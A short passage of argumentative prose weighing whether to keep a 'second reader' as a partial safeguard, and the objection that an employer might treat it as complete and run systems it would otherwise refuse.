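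A colleague who still wants her to drop the second reader has to show that it would be useless at the levels where her employer will rely on it, or that it would do harm. He might argue that the employer will mistake a partial measure for a complete one and run systems it would otherwise have refused. That objection is serious, and he can check it by asking the employer which systems it would refuse to run with one reader, and whether it would run them with two.
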